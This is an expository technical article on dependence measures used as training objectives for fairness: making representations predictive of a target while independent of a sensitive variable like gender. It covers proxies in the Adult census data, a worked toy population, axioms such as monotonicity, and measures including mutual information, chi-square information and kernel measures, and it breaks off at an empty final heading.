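# Statistical dependence measures as training objectives: keeping what predicts a target while removing a sensitive variable

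## The problem: a representation that predicts one thing and hides another

A dependence measure is a number that describes how strongly two random variables are related. Correlation is the most familiar example. Statisticians have devised many others, mostly to analyse existing data, but in machine learning a model can also be trained to increase or decrease them. Fairness and privacy researchers can use this to turn data about a person into a new representation that still predicts a target, such as income, but no longer reveals a sensitive variable, such as gender. Training increases the representation's dependence on the target and decreases its dependence on the sensitive variable. Whether this works depends a good deal on the measure used.

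### Why deleting the column fails

UCI's *Adult* (1996) is a table of 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census database. It has 14 columns, including age, education, occupation and sex, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that 68% of the records are for men, and that 31.25% of the men earn more than $50,000, compared with 11.36% of the women. Suppose a bank wants to use such a prediction in its loan decisions without letting gender play a part.

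Deleting the gender column, the obvious remedy, barely changed accuracy or disparate impact when *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) tested it with logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting. Disparate impact is the rate at which a model predicts high income for women divided by the rate for men. The same ratio in the data itself is about 0.36, far below the 0.8 that often serves as a legal threshold. The trained models had even lower ratios, with or without the column.

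The reason is that the other columns also carry information about gender. One of them, "relationship", has Husband and Wife among its values, so it encodes gender in most cases, as *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out. Ceccon and colleagues trained a classifier to recover gender from everything except the gender column and reached an AUC of 0.935. This means that, for a randomly chosen man and woman, the classifier gives the man the higher score for being male about 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

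One could delete "relationship" too, and then more columns. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports an experiment that also removed the columns most correlated with gender. A classifier could still predict gender well, but income prediction became worse, since deleting a column removes its information about income. Some inputs, such as images, have no columns to delete, and Ceccon and colleagues recovered patients' gender from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.998.

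### The terms, on a population of 200

The alternative is to compute new columns instead of choosing among the old ones. Let X be the input, Y the target and A the sensitive variable. A representation R(X) is the output of a function R applied to the input. In practice R is often a neural network that turns a record into a short list of numbers, and later predictors receive only that list as input.

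We can try out the definitions on an invented population of 100 men and 100 women. X has two columns, which record whether a person has a degree and whether they work long hours. Y is whether they have a high income, and A is gender.

| Degree | Long hours | Men | Women | High-income men | High-income women | Share with high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | 10 | 28 | 7 | 70% |
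| yes | no | 10 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 40% |
| no | yes | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 40% |
| no | no | 10 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 10% |

Two variables U and W are independent when P(U = u and W = w) = P(U = u) × P(W = w) for all values u and w, so learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Degree and gender are independent here because half of the 200 people are men, half have a degree, and a quarter (50) are men with a degree. Long hours and gender are dependent, since 80 men work long hours and only 20 women do.

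Two variables are conditionally independent if the same product rule holds within each value of a third variable. Income and gender are dependent in the table as a whole, with 49 high-income men and 31 high-income women. But in the second row, 4 of 10 men and 16 of 40 women have a high income, which is 40% in both cases. Men's and women's rates also match within every other row, so income and gender are independent given X.

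A representation R(X) is sufficient if X and Y are independent given R(X), so that once R(X) is known, nothing else in X helps predict Y. For example, let R(X) be the number of "yes" entries in a record, which can be 0, 1 or 2. This count merges the two middle rows, which have the same income rate, so it loses which entry was "yes" but no information about income. The trivial choice R(X) = X is always sufficient.

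Demographic parity means that predictions are independent of A. A rule that predicts high income for everyone with a count of 2 violates it, since it picks 40% of the men and 10% of the women, while a rule based on the degree alone satisfies it by picking 50% of each. (Equalised odds, a rival criterion, compares only people with the same true Y.) *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) sets a stricter requirement, that the representation R(X) itself be independent of A. Any predictor later built using only R(X) then satisfies demographic parity, even if its builder doesn't aim for it.

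### Correlation is too weak a test

R(X) can be uncorrelated with A and still contain information about it. Let U be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let W = U². Their covariance is E[UW] − E[U]E[W]. The second term is zero because U averages to zero, and the first is E[U³], which is zero because the cubes of −1 and 1 cancel. So the correlation is zero, although U determines W completely. The two variables are dependent, since P(W = 0) is 1/3 but P(W = 0 | U = 0) is 1. Correlation misses this because it measures how well a straight line fits, and the best-fitting line here is flat. The covariance is also zero for any other U that is symmetric about zero and has a finite third moment.

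When A has two values, zero correlation with A means that both groups have the same average. For example, a one-number representation could be 5 for every man and either 0 or 10, with equal probability, for every woman. Both groups average 5, so the correlation is zero, but anyone who sees the number can tell the person's gender.

This matters in practice because the later predictor may be nonlinear. The tool *Correlation Remover* applies a linear transformation to the other features to reduce their linear dependence on A. In tests on census income data from Alabama, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found it most effective when the later predictor was logistic regression, a linear model, and less effective with random forests and boosted trees. The simplest version of *KINDER* (2026), a method for erasing a sensitive variable from a representation, guarantees equal group means.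 Its proof of full independence also assumes that the quantities the method matches determine the whole distribution. A training objective is therefore safer with a measure that is zero only when the variables are independent.

### Two aims, and when they conflict

V[U,W] denotes such a measure of the dependence between U and W. The first aim is to make the relevance, V[R(X),Y], large, and the second is to make the leakage, V[R(X),A], small. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, since keeping all of X gives full relevance and a coin toss gives zero leakage. Besse and colleagues mention the coin toss as a decision rule that is perfectly fair but pointless.

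In the invented population, the best rule based on the count predicts income correctly for 140 of the 200 people, but the count also carries information about gender. The degree alone carries none, and the best rule based on it is correct for 130 people. Predicting low income for everybody is correct for 120. Demographic parity therefore halves the improvement that X allows over this baseline, from 20 extra correct predictions to 10, and no rule using these two columns can do better while satisfying parity.

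For a yes-or-no Y, a representation R(X) can be both sufficient for Y and independent of A exactly when the score, P(Y = 1 | X), is independent of A. If R(X) is sufficient, the score equals P(Y = 1 | R(X)). The score is then a function of R(X), so if R(X) is independent of A, the score is too. Conversely, the score is itself a sufficient representation, so if it is independent of A, it meets both conditions. In the table, the score is not independent of A, since 40 men but only 10 women have a score of 70%.

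Now suppose that A bears on Y only through X, as it does in the table and as it must whenever A is one of the columns of X. The average score among men is then just the share of men with a high income, and likewise for women. Any income gap makes the two averages differ, which rules out an independent score. This is the ordinary case, and the reason for the conflict. (If Y and A are related in some way that X does not reflect at all, a sufficient representation need not leak anything.)

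The reverse does not hold. Zhou and colleagues state as a theorem that their method attains both aims when Y and A are independent, but independence is not enough. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, with high-income rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and let A = X². Among people with A = 1, the rate is the average of 10% and 90%, which is 50%, the same as for A = 0, so Y and A are independent. But the three scores all differ, so any sufficient representation reveals X, and with it A. The same happens if X is normally distributed, the score rises symmetrically around 50%, and A records whether X is far from zero. The theorem needs the stronger condition that the score is independent of A. In the simulations that Zhou and colleagues ran for the independent case, Y and A depend on separate entries of X, a setting where this problem does not arise.

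Privacy researchers know this problem under other names. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a résumé that should inform a hiring decision without disclosing gender or disability. It notes that what fairness researchers call demographic parity, a form of independence, is called "perfect privacy" or "perfect secrecy" in the privacy literature, where one version of the trade-off is called the "privacy funnel". *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the legal principle that organisations should collect only the personal data they need, calls it naive to measure privacy risk by counting the sensitive features someone can access, because the count ignores correlations between features, which also make column deletion fail.

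Zamani and colleagues also describe a case in which a representation with zero leakage is useless. Suppose the long-hours column were the only input, and that men make up 80% of the people who work long hours and 20% of the others. For any representation computed from that column, even with random noise added, the probability that a person is a man given R(X) = r is 0.2 + 0.6 × P(long hours | R(X) = r). If that probability is the same for every r, then so is the probability of long hours, which means R(X) is independent of its input and can't help predict income or anything else. The same is true whenever the matrix of probabilities of each sensitive value given each input value is invertible. Allowing a little leakage can make the representation useful in such cases, so Zamani and colleagues bound the leakage instead of forbidding it.

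### Where the formulation came from

The relevance half is older and began as a way to visualize data. In *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, Li (1991) wanted to replace a long list of explanatory variables with weighted sums of them, few enough to plot, without losing any information about the response. He required the response to be independent of the original variables given the weighted sums, which is sufficiency as defined above, restricted to linear R. Li called this "effective dimension reduction". In one simulation with 400 observations, he reduced ten variables to two. Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) gave a definition that covers reductions in general and includes R. A. Fisher's much older notion of a sufficient statistic.

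Li's own method averages the explanatory variables within slices of the response and looks for the main directions in which those averages vary, without maximising a dependence measure. *Direct Estimation of the Derivative of Quadratic Mutual Information* (2015) describes a later method that does maximise one, which Suzuki and Sugiyama published in 2013. It searches for the linear reduction with the largest "squared-loss mutual information" with the response. This quantity is zero exactly when the reduction and the response are independent, and it matches the value for the full set of explanatory variables exactly when the reduction is sufficient. From 2020, statisticians extended the approach to neural networks, which allowed R to be nonlinear, and set out the properties a measure needs for this purpose. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence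 Analysis* (2025) still uses the linear version, applying it to fairness, and acknowledges that it can miss nonlinear dependence in the representation.

None of the earlier statistical work dealt with hiding a variable. Research on fair representations began separately in machine learning, with a 2013 paper by Zemel and others that used demographic parity as its criterion. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues used the same measure for prediction and hiding, maximising it between R(X) and Y and minimising it between R(X) and A. They require that the measure be zero exactly at independence, that no measurable function R can increase it, and that R leave it unchanged exactly when R(U) is sufficient.

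## The three requirements and what each one secures

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Dimension Reduction for Supervised Representation Learning*, had already listed the three properties that Zhou and colleagues require, though only for the purpose of prediction. Let U be a variable that someone may process further, and let W be a variable that stays fixed. For every U and W, a measure V has to meet these requirements:

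- Independence requirement: V[U,W] is never negative, and it is zero exactly when U and W are independent.
- Monotonicity requirement: V[R(U),W] ≤ V[U,W] for every measurable function R.
- Equality requirement: V[R(U),W] = V[U,W] exactly when U and W are independent given R(U).

Measurability is a technical condition that any function a computer can evaluate meets. W is the target Y when we measure relevance and the sensitive variable A when we measure leakage.

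When W is a yes-or-no variable, one simple measure meets all three requirements. Let V[U,W] be the variance, across the population, of the score P(W = 1 | U). The variance is zero exactly when everybody has the same score, which means that U and W are independent. Replacing U with R(U) merges people into larger groups and gives everyone in a group the group's average score. By the law of total variance,

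V[U,W] = V[R(U),W] + the average variance of the original scores within groups.

The last term can't be negative, which proves monotonicity. It is zero exactly when the members of each group all had the same score already. In that case, U doesn't help predict W once R(U) is known, which proves equality. *A simple measure of conditional dependence* (2019) does the same for a numerical W by averaging the variance of P(W ≥ t | U) over thresholds t.

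These are the values of the variance measure for the invented population of 200 people, with income as Y and gender as A:

| Representation | Relevance | Leakage | Sufficient for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both columns | 0.045 | 0.09 | yes |
| Count of "yes" entries | 0.045 | 0.045 | yes |
| Long hours only | 0.0225 | 0.09 | no |
| Degree only | 0.0225 | 0 | no |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | no |

### Relevance: the maximisers are the sufficient representations

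If training searches a class of functions that contains at least one sufficient representation, then a function in the class maximises V[R(X),Y] exactly when it is sufficient. By monotonicity, V[R(X),Y] cannot exceed V[X,Y]. By the equality requirement, sufficient functions reach this bound and no others do.

The proof uses the equality requirement in both directions, and some measures satisfy only one. An example is the number of correct income predictions above the baseline of 120. It satisfies monotonicity, since anyone who has the full record can compute R(X) first and then predict. It also never drops when R(X) is sufficient. Both columns together give 20 extra correct predictions. Using only the answer to "is the count 2?" also gives 20, with high income predicted for 50 people (35 correctly) and low income for the other 150 (105 correctly). That answer is not sufficient, because it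 merges people who have a 40% chance of a high income with people who have a 10% chance. A model trained on this measure could discard the distinction without lowering its score, and a later user who needed it couldn't recover it.

V[X,Y] also has to be finite. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. Kinney and Atwal (2013) point out in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* that it is infinite when one continuous variable is an exact function of another. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X, then the smaller of X and 1/2 also has infinite mutual information with Y, even though it is the same for every X above 1/2. Adding a little noise to Y makes the mutual information finite in both cases.

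The condition on the class is stricter than it looks. R(X) = X is always sufficient, but a representation usually has fewer numbers than X. A measurable function can still encode two numbers as one without loss, for example by interleaving their digits. Standard neural networks can't do this for every pair of numbers, because they compute continuous functions and no continuous function can. Whether a network can compute a short sufficient representation therefore depends on how Y relates to X.

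If no function in the class is sufficient, the requirements no longer determine which one is best, and different measures can rank the functions differently. Suppose the representation in the invented population must be a single yes or no. The question "is the count 0?" then has the highest mutual information, 0.104 bits, compared with 0.090 for "is the count 2?". The count itself has 0.148. Yet the best predictions from "is the count 0?" are correct for only 120 people, no better than the baseline, because exactly half of the people with a count of 1 or 2 have a high income. The best predictions from "is the count 2?" are correct for 140. The variance measure gives both questions the same relevance, 0.03.

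### Leakage: zero means independence, and any other value is a ceiling

Under the independence requirement, V[R(X),A] = 0 exactly when R(X) is independent of A. A constant representation is independent of A, so in any class that contains the constants, the minimum of the leakage term is zero and the minimisers are exactly the representations independent of A. Correlation can be zero even when R(X) depends on A, as in the earlier example where the representation was 5 for every man and 0 or 10 for every woman.

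At exactly zero leakage, monotonicity adds nothing, because any function of a variable independent of A is itself independent of A. It matters when some leakage remains, which is the usual situation in practice. Suppose that a bank receives R(X) and computes a credit score h(R(X)) from it. Monotonicity gives

V[h(R(X)),A] ≤ V[R(X),A],

so whoever trained the representation can measure its leakage once, and the result is a ceiling for every later user, including one who tries to recover A. Correlation provides no ceiling. In the earlier example, U was uncorrelated with W = U², but a later user can square U and raise the correlation to 1.

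The ceiling is in the units of V, but it can be converted into a limit on how often someone can guess A correctly from R(X). Suppose V is the variance measure and there are equal numbers of men and women, and let p be the probability that a person is a man given R(X). The best guess is correct with probability 1/2 + E|p − 1/2|, which is at most 1/2 + √V[R(X),A]. For the count, this limit is 71%, and the best guess is right for 65% of people. For both columns together, both figures are 80%.

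Making R(X) independent of the sensitive variable A doesn't prevent someone from learning A by combining R(X) with other data. For example, suppose A and Z are independent fair coin tosses, and R(X) records whether they match. R(X) and Z are each independent of A, but anyone who has both can determine A exactly.

Monotonicity also identifies the sufficient representation with the least leakage. In *Dependence Induced Representations*, Xu and Zheng (2024) define a minimal sufficient statistic as a sufficient representation that is a function of every other sufficient one. By monotonicity with W = A, it leaks no more than any of them. For a yes-or-no Y, the score P(Y = 1 | X) is minimal in this sense. In the table, the count carries the same information as the score, so its leakage of 0.045 is the lowest possible without giving up relevance. The relevance term alone doesn't favour the count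 over keeping both columns, which leaks twice as much.

The relevance proof requires monotonicity and equality, while the leakage argument requires independence and monotonicity. Zhou and colleagues use one measure for both terms, but the proofs allow a different measure for each. The leakage term can use a measure that fails the equality requirement. For relevance, the measure doesn't have to be zero at independence, since adding a constant doesn't change where the maximum occurs.

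### How the requirements depend on one another

The independence requirement mostly follows from the other two; the only extra assumption needed is that V[c,W] = 0 for a constant c. Let R be the function that always returns c. Monotonicity then gives V[U,W] ≥ V[c,W] = 0. By the equality requirement, V[U,W] = 0 exactly when U and W are independent given c, which is ordinary independence because c is constant.

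If V[c,W] isn't zero, one can subtract it from V[U,W]. For example, when W is a yes-or-no variable, V[U,W] can be minus the smallest average squared error with which U can predict W. For income, this is −0.24 when U is a constant and −0.195 when U is both columns. The difference is 0.045, which is the relevance in the table. In general, the subtraction turns this measure into the variance measure. Training a network to predict Y with low squared error therefore also pushes up the relevance of its internal representation.

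Monotonicity alone implies that one-to-one maps leave V unchanged, as Ansari and Fuchs (2025), in *An ordering for the strength of functional dependence*, also note. If T is one-to-one, U is a function of T(U), so monotonicity applies in both directions:

V[T(U),W] ≤ V[U,W] = V[T⁻¹(T(U)),W] ≤ V[T(U),W].

Training therefore can't lower the leakage by dividing every number in R(X) by 1,000, or raise the relevance by multiplying them. This also means the best representation is never unique.

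A designer may also add random noise to a representation, for example to protect privacy, and monotonicity as stated covers only deterministic functions. The equality requirement extends it. Suppose that Z is a noisy version of U, and that Z and W are independent given U, so that the noise carries no information about W. Now treat Z as part of the input:

V[Z,W] ≤ V[(U,Z),W] = V[U,W].

The inequality follows from monotonicity, since Z is a function of the pair (U,Z). The equality holds because U is also a function of the pair and the pair is independent of W given U. Together they give the data processing inequality, which *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) treats as a natural requirement in its own right. *A direct extension of Azadkia & Chatterjee's rank correlation to multi-response vectors* (2022) gives this proof for a particular coefficient.

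A measure can satisfy independence and monotonicity and still rise when irrelevant information is added to U. For a U with finitely many values, let V[U,W] be the entropy of U (the average number of bits needed to record it) if U and W are dependent, and zero if they are independent. V satisfies independence by definition, and monotonicity because a function of U never has more entropy than U. But when U and W are dependent, attaching an unrelated fair coin toss to U raises V by one bit, even though the toss carries no information about W.

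In the other direction, the data processing inequality implies monotonicity, since R(U) is a special case of Z. It also implies half of the equality requirement. If U and W are independent given R(U), then U counts as a noisy version of R(U), so V[U,W] ≤ V[R(U),W]. Together with monotonicity, this makes the two values equal. The inequality doesn't imply the other half, that equal values imply sufficiency. For example, accuracy above the baseline satisfies the data processing inequality, but its values can be equal when R(U) is not sufficient.

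### Self-equitability

Statisticians reached the same half of the equality requirement while working on a different question. Reshef and others proposed that a good measure should be "equitable", giving similar values to equally noisy relationships whatever their shape. They offered the maximal information coefficient, a rescaled form of mutual information, as a measure with this property. Kinney and Atwal then defined equitability as the requirement that, whenever y = f(x) + noise, D[x;y] depends only on R²[f(x);y], the squared correlation between y and its noiseless value.

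They then proved that no useful measure can satisfy it. Suppose y = x + noise. The definition lets the distribution of the noise depend on f(x), so for any one-to-one function h, we can also write y as h(x) plus a different noise term. The same function must then give D[x;y] when applied to either R²[x;y] or R²[h(x);y]. These two numbers generally differ, so the function must be constant.

Kinney and Atwal's replacement, self-equitability, requires D[x;y] = D[f(x);y] whenever x and y are independent given f(x). In a regression with noise independent of x, D then depends on how noisy the relationship is, not on the shape of f. They derive self-equitability from the data processing inequality, by the argument given above, and show that the maximal information coefficient violates both self-equitability and the inequality.

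For training, self-equitability means that compressing X to a sufficient representation never lowers the relevance. But an insufficient representation may still achieve the same relevance, so self-equitability can't replace the full equality requirement. The rearranged correlations in *Rearranged dependence measures* (Strothmann, Dette and Siburg, 2022) satisfy a data processing inequality and a one-sided version of self-equitability. Both hold for continuous variables, so they don't cover a representation that takes only a few values.

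### Older lists of axioms

Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, gave the first well-known list of properties for a dependence measure, consisting of seven postulates. Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux (2019), in *The Hellinger correlation*, revised the list for continuous variables and added the data processing inequality. Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021), in *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*, present four axioms built around continuity. The six properties that Ansari and Fuchs collect from recent work come closest to what is needed for training. These properties describe adding variables instead of removing information, but the content is the same.

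| Property | Rényi | Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux | Arató and colleagues | Ansari and Fuchs | Needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero exactly at independence | yes | yes | yes | yes | for leakage |
| Monotonicity | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equality exactly at conditional independence | no | one direction | no | yes | for relevance |
| Symmetry, V[U,W] = V[W,U] | yes | yes | no | no | no |
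| Range from 0 to 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Value fixed or ordered by correlation for normal variables | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Continuity | no | no | yes | no | no |

Rényi called the range arbitrary, since the value "serves only for comparison". If V meets the three requirements, so does any strictly increasing function of V that maps zero to zero, such as its square root. The values for normal variables are also a matter of scale.

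Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux argue for symmetry by defining dependence as whatever is needed, beyond the two marginals, to reconstruct a joint distribution. Swapping the variables doesn't change what is needed. *A New Class of Nonsymmetric Multivariate Dependence Measures* (2015) argues against symmetry because complete dependence is not symmetric, even though independence is. For example, X determines X², but the sign of X can't be recovered from X². Training doesn't require symmetry, because the representation is always the first argument in V[R(X),Y] and V[R(X),A], and no proof above swaps the arguments.

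No measure can satisfy both the equality requirement and Rényi's postulate that the measure takes its maximum value, 1, whenever either variable is a function of the other. Let U be the roll of a fair four-sided die, let W = U, and let R(U) record whether the roll is odd. Under Rényi's postulate, V[U,W] = 1, and V[R(U),W] = 1 because R(U) is a function of W. Since these values are equal, the equality requirement implies that U and W are independent given R(U). They are not, because knowing whether the roll is odd leaves two possible values, and U determines which one W takes.

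Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux's list has the same problem. They require the value 1 when a single source of randomness generates both variables along a curve. If U is uniform between −1 and 1 and W = U, both U and U² get the value 1 with W, though U² has lost the sign. Ansari and Fuchs avoid the conflict by requiring 1 only when the target is a function of the input, which works because their measures aren't symmetric.

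The same postulate settles a disagreement about which measures satisfy Rényi's full list. Rényi wrote that both maximal correlation and Linfoot's measure do. Maximal correlation is the largest correlation attainable between a function of U and a function of W, and Linfoot's measure is √(1 − e^(−2I)), where I is the mutual information in nats. Bell (1962), in *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence*, accepts only maximal correlation. Bell is right, because Linfoot's measure fails the postulate for a fair coin and an exact copy of it. In that case I = ln 2, so the measure is √(3/4), or about 0.87, but the postulate requires 1.

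Continuity poses a more serious problem, because it is desirable but conflicts with monotonicity. Arató and colleagues require that a small change in the joint distribution cause only a small change in the measure V, since otherwise a tiny perturbation could reverse a conclusion. They state a theorem that no measure left unchanged by every one-to-one map can meet this requirement.

Let Y be uniform between 0 and 1, and form U by swapping its first k decimal digits with the next k. With k = 2, 0.3719 becomes 0.1937. The swap is one-to-one, so monotonicity gives V[U,Y] = V[Y,Y], a positive number that is the same for every k. But the first k digits of U are independent of the first k digits of Y, so as k grows, the joint distribution approaches that of two independent variables, for which V must be zero. A measure that satisfies both independence and monotonicity therefore can't be continuous.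 Distance correlation satisfies all four axioms of Arató and colleagues, so it can't satisfy monotonicity.

Which property to give up depends on who will use the representation. Someone who knows about the digit exchange can undo it and recover Y exactly, even though a continuous measure would show almost no dependence for large k. A guarantee against every later user therefore requires monotonicity. But monotone measures are harder to estimate. Maximal correlation, for instance, is almost always 1 when computed directly from a sample, as Arató and colleagues note.

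Ansari and Fuchs propose one more property, that V should fall when the noise in Y = f(X) + noise increases, and they prove that their six properties don't imply it. This property would help in comparing targets, but the training objective doesn't need it because the target stays fixed during training and only R changes.

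## Measures that meet all three requirements, and measures that lose the third

The variance measure works only for a yes-or-no W, but it is one case of a general construction. It averages the squared difference between the score P(W = 1 | U) and the overall rate P(W = 1). When W has more than two values, we can compare whole distributions instead. Let P(W | U) be the distribution of W among people with a given value of U, and let P(W) be its distribution in the whole population. Let D(P,Q) be a number that describes how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q, with D(Q,Q) = 0. Then define

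V[U,W] = E[D(P(W | U), P(W))],

where the average runs over U. If W is ethnicity and U is a representation, V describes how much the ethnic mix among people with the same representation differs, on average, from the mix in the population.

The three requirements then depend on the shape of D. It is convex in its first argument if a mixture of two distributions is never further from Q than the two are on average:

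D(½P₁ + ½P₂, Q) ≤ ½D(P₁,Q) + ½D(P₂,Q).

It is strictly convex if the left side is smaller whenever P₁ and P₂ differ. The squared difference between two rates is strictly convex, while the absolute difference is convex but not strictly so.

### Why convexity is what matters

A function R merges values of U into groups. The distribution of W within a group is the average of the distributions that went into it, so P(W | R(U)) is the average of P(W | U) given R(U). Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Within each group, therefore,

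D(P(W | R(U)), P(W)) ≤ E[D(P(W | U), P(W)) | R(U)].

Averaging over the groups gives V[R(U),W] ≤ V[U,W], which is monotonicity.

Now suppose that D is strictly convex and V[U,W] is finite. Then the two sides are equal only if P(W | U) is the same for everyone in a group, apart from cases of probability zero, which means that U and W are independent given R(U). Conversely, if U and W are independent given R(U), then P(W | U) and P(W | R(U)) are the same distribution, so the two values of V are equal. This proves the equality requirement. The independence requirement follows, as before, by taking R to be constant, because V[c,W] = D(P(W),P(W)) = 0.

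In *Convexity and measures of statistical association*, Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues (2025) prove that convexity of D is also necessary for a measure of this form to be monotone, given a mild continuity condition. They also show that two other properties require the convexity inequality to be strict only in certain cases. For V to be zero only at independence, the inequality must be strict when the midpoint of P₁ and P₂ is P(W). For V to reach its maximum only when W is a function of U, it must be strict for distributions that are each concentrated on a single value.

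The equality requirement is not among the properties they study, and it holds only if D is strict for every pair of distinct distributions. Let W have finitely many values, and suppose that D is not strict for some pair P₁ and P₂. Let U have two rare, equally likely values, with W distributed as P₁ for one and P₂ for the other, and a third value chosen so that the overall distribution of W is P(W). Merging the two rare values leaves V unchanged but loses information about W.

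### Mutual information

One large family of suitable D compares the two distributions through their ratio:

D(P,Q) = Σ Q(w) f(P(w)/Q(w)),

where the sum runs over the values of W and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Statisticians call these f-divergences. If f is strictly convex, so is D, at least when W has finitely many values. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) contains a version of the equality result for this family. It proves that processing lowers the divergence between two distributions unless it merges only outcomes with the same ratio. If the two distributions are the joint distribution of U and W and the product of their marginals, outcomes with the same ratios are values of U with the same P(W | U). One direction is much older. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015)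 credits Kullback and Leibler with the proof that sufficient statistics preserve the divergence named after them, and Liese and Vajda with the extension to f-divergences.

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives mutual information:

I(U;W) = Σ P(u,w) log [P(u,w) / (P(u)P(w))].

Mutual information meets all three requirements whenever it is finite. When W takes k values, mutual information is at most log k, so for a yes-or-no target it never exceeds one bit.

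It also has an exact formula for what a representation loses. The chain rule splits the information in a pair of variables into the information in one and what the other adds:

I((X,R(X));Y) = I(R(X);Y) + I(X;Y | R(X)).

The left side is just I(X;Y), because R(X) is a function of X. Hence

I(X;Y) − I(R(X);Y) = I(X;Y | R(X)).

The right side is the information about Y that X still holds once R(X) is known. It is also how much the lowest achievable log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, rises when a later predictor uses R(X) instead of X.

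In the invented population, the count carries 0.148 bits of information about income. Recording only whether the count is 2 loses 0.058 of those bits, all by merging people with counts of 0 and 1.

The equality requirement alone only describes what happens at the exact maximum, which training rarely reaches. The formula for the loss covers the rest. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, a loss of δ nats limits the average change in a yes-or-no score:

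E|P(Y = 1 | X) − P(Y = 1 | R(X))| ≤ √(δ/2).

A loss of 0.01 bits (about 0.007 nats) therefore changes people's scores by at most 5.9 percentage points on average. For the question "is the count 2?", the bound is 14 points and the true average change is 10.

### Chi-square information

With f(t) = (t − 1)², the same construction gives chi-square information, which statisticians also call mean square contingency:

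χ²(U;W) = Σ P(u)P(w) [P(u,w)/(P(u)P(w)) − 1]².

For a yes-or-no W, chi-square information is the variance measure divided by the variance of W. In the invented population, the count's relevance to income is therefore 0.045/0.24, or 0.1875, and its leakage about gender is 0.045/0.25, or 0.18. For a W with k values, chi-square information is at most k − 1.

The loss again has a simple form. The law of total variance gives

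χ²(X;Y) − χ²(R(X);Y) = Σ E[(P(y | X) − P(y | R(X)))²] / P(y),

where the sum runs over the values of Y. A representation close to the maximum therefore has nearly the right probability for each value of Y.

Dividing by P(y) gives rare values more weight. Suppose A records membership of a minority that makes up 1% of the population, and a representation reveals it completely. Chi-square information is then 1, as it would be for two groups of equal size. Mutual information is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for equal groups. A leakage penalty based on mutual information is therefore much smaller when the representation reveals membership of a small minority.

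Chi-square information is always at least as large as mutual information in nats, because log z ≤ z − 1, so making it low guarantees that mutual information is low too. For the count and gender, chi-square information is 0.18 and mutual information is 0.096 nats.

### A kernel version

A kernel k(w,w′) measures how similar two values are. One example is the Gaussian kernel exp(−(w − w′)²/2σ²). The mean embedding of a distribution P is the function that maps each value to its average similarity to a random draw from P. If D is the squared distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q, then V is the average squared distance between the mean embeddings of P(W | U) and P(W).

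The proof of strict convexity takes one line. If a and b are the embeddings of P₁ and P₂, measured from that of Q, then

½‖a‖² + ½‖b‖² − ‖½a + ½b‖² = ¼‖a − b‖².

The right side is positive unless the two embeddings coincide. A kernel is characteristic, as Gaussian kernels are, if different distributions always have different embeddings. With a characteristic kernel, the measure therefore meets all three requirements, and a bounded kernel also keeps it finite.

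The measure is the average similarity of W between two people with the same U, minus the average similarity between two people drawn at random from the whole population. If the kernel is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones, the average similarity is the probability that the two values match. In the invented population, two people with the same record match on income with probability 61%, and two random people with probability 52%. The relevance is therefore 0.09, twice the variance measure.

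This construction puts a kernel only on W. U enters only through the groups it defines, so the units and encoding of the representation don't affect the measure. They do affect HSIC, which also uses a kernel on U. Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate monotonicity with an equivalent measure. In a simulation, it fell from 3.47 to about 1.69 when they replaced a normally distributed input with its sine.

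### Targets without noise

Every f-divergence has the same problem as mutual information with noiseless continuous targets. In an example from Borgonovo and colleagues, X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, X₂ is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X₁X₂. Knowing X₁ determines Y except for its sign, which depends on X₂ too. Yet mutual information and chi-square information with Y are infinite both for X₁ alone and for the two inputs together.

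A bounded measure doesn't solve this. The squared Hellinger distance, which comes from the strictly convex function f(t) = ½(√t − 1)², never exceeds 1, and Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux prefer it partly for that reason. But in this example it equals 1 with or without X₂. P(Y | X₁) is concentrated on two points, each of which has probability zero under the continuous distribution P(Y), so the two distributions don't overlap and any f-divergence between them is already at its maximum. The Hellinger measure meets the equality requirement when W has finitely many values, or when the joint distribution has a density relative to the product of the marginals. A little noise in Y is usually enough to satisfy the second condition.

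The kernel version avoids this problem. Two values of Y with the same X₁ differ half the time, while two with the same X₁ and X₂ never differ, so the average similarity is lower without X₂.

Mutual information can also be misleading when it is finite. Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux describe a pair of continuous variables that falls evenly across one large square with probability 1 − a, and otherwise falls in one of m tiny squares along the diagonal. Mutual information then contains a term a log m, so increasing m can make it arbitrarily large, even when a is very small and the variables are almost independent. Chi-square information is more fragile, because it is infinite whenever the variables have any "tail dependence", a tendency for their extreme values to occur together. These problems don't arise when the target or sensitive variable is yes-or-no.

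### The normalised kernel measure

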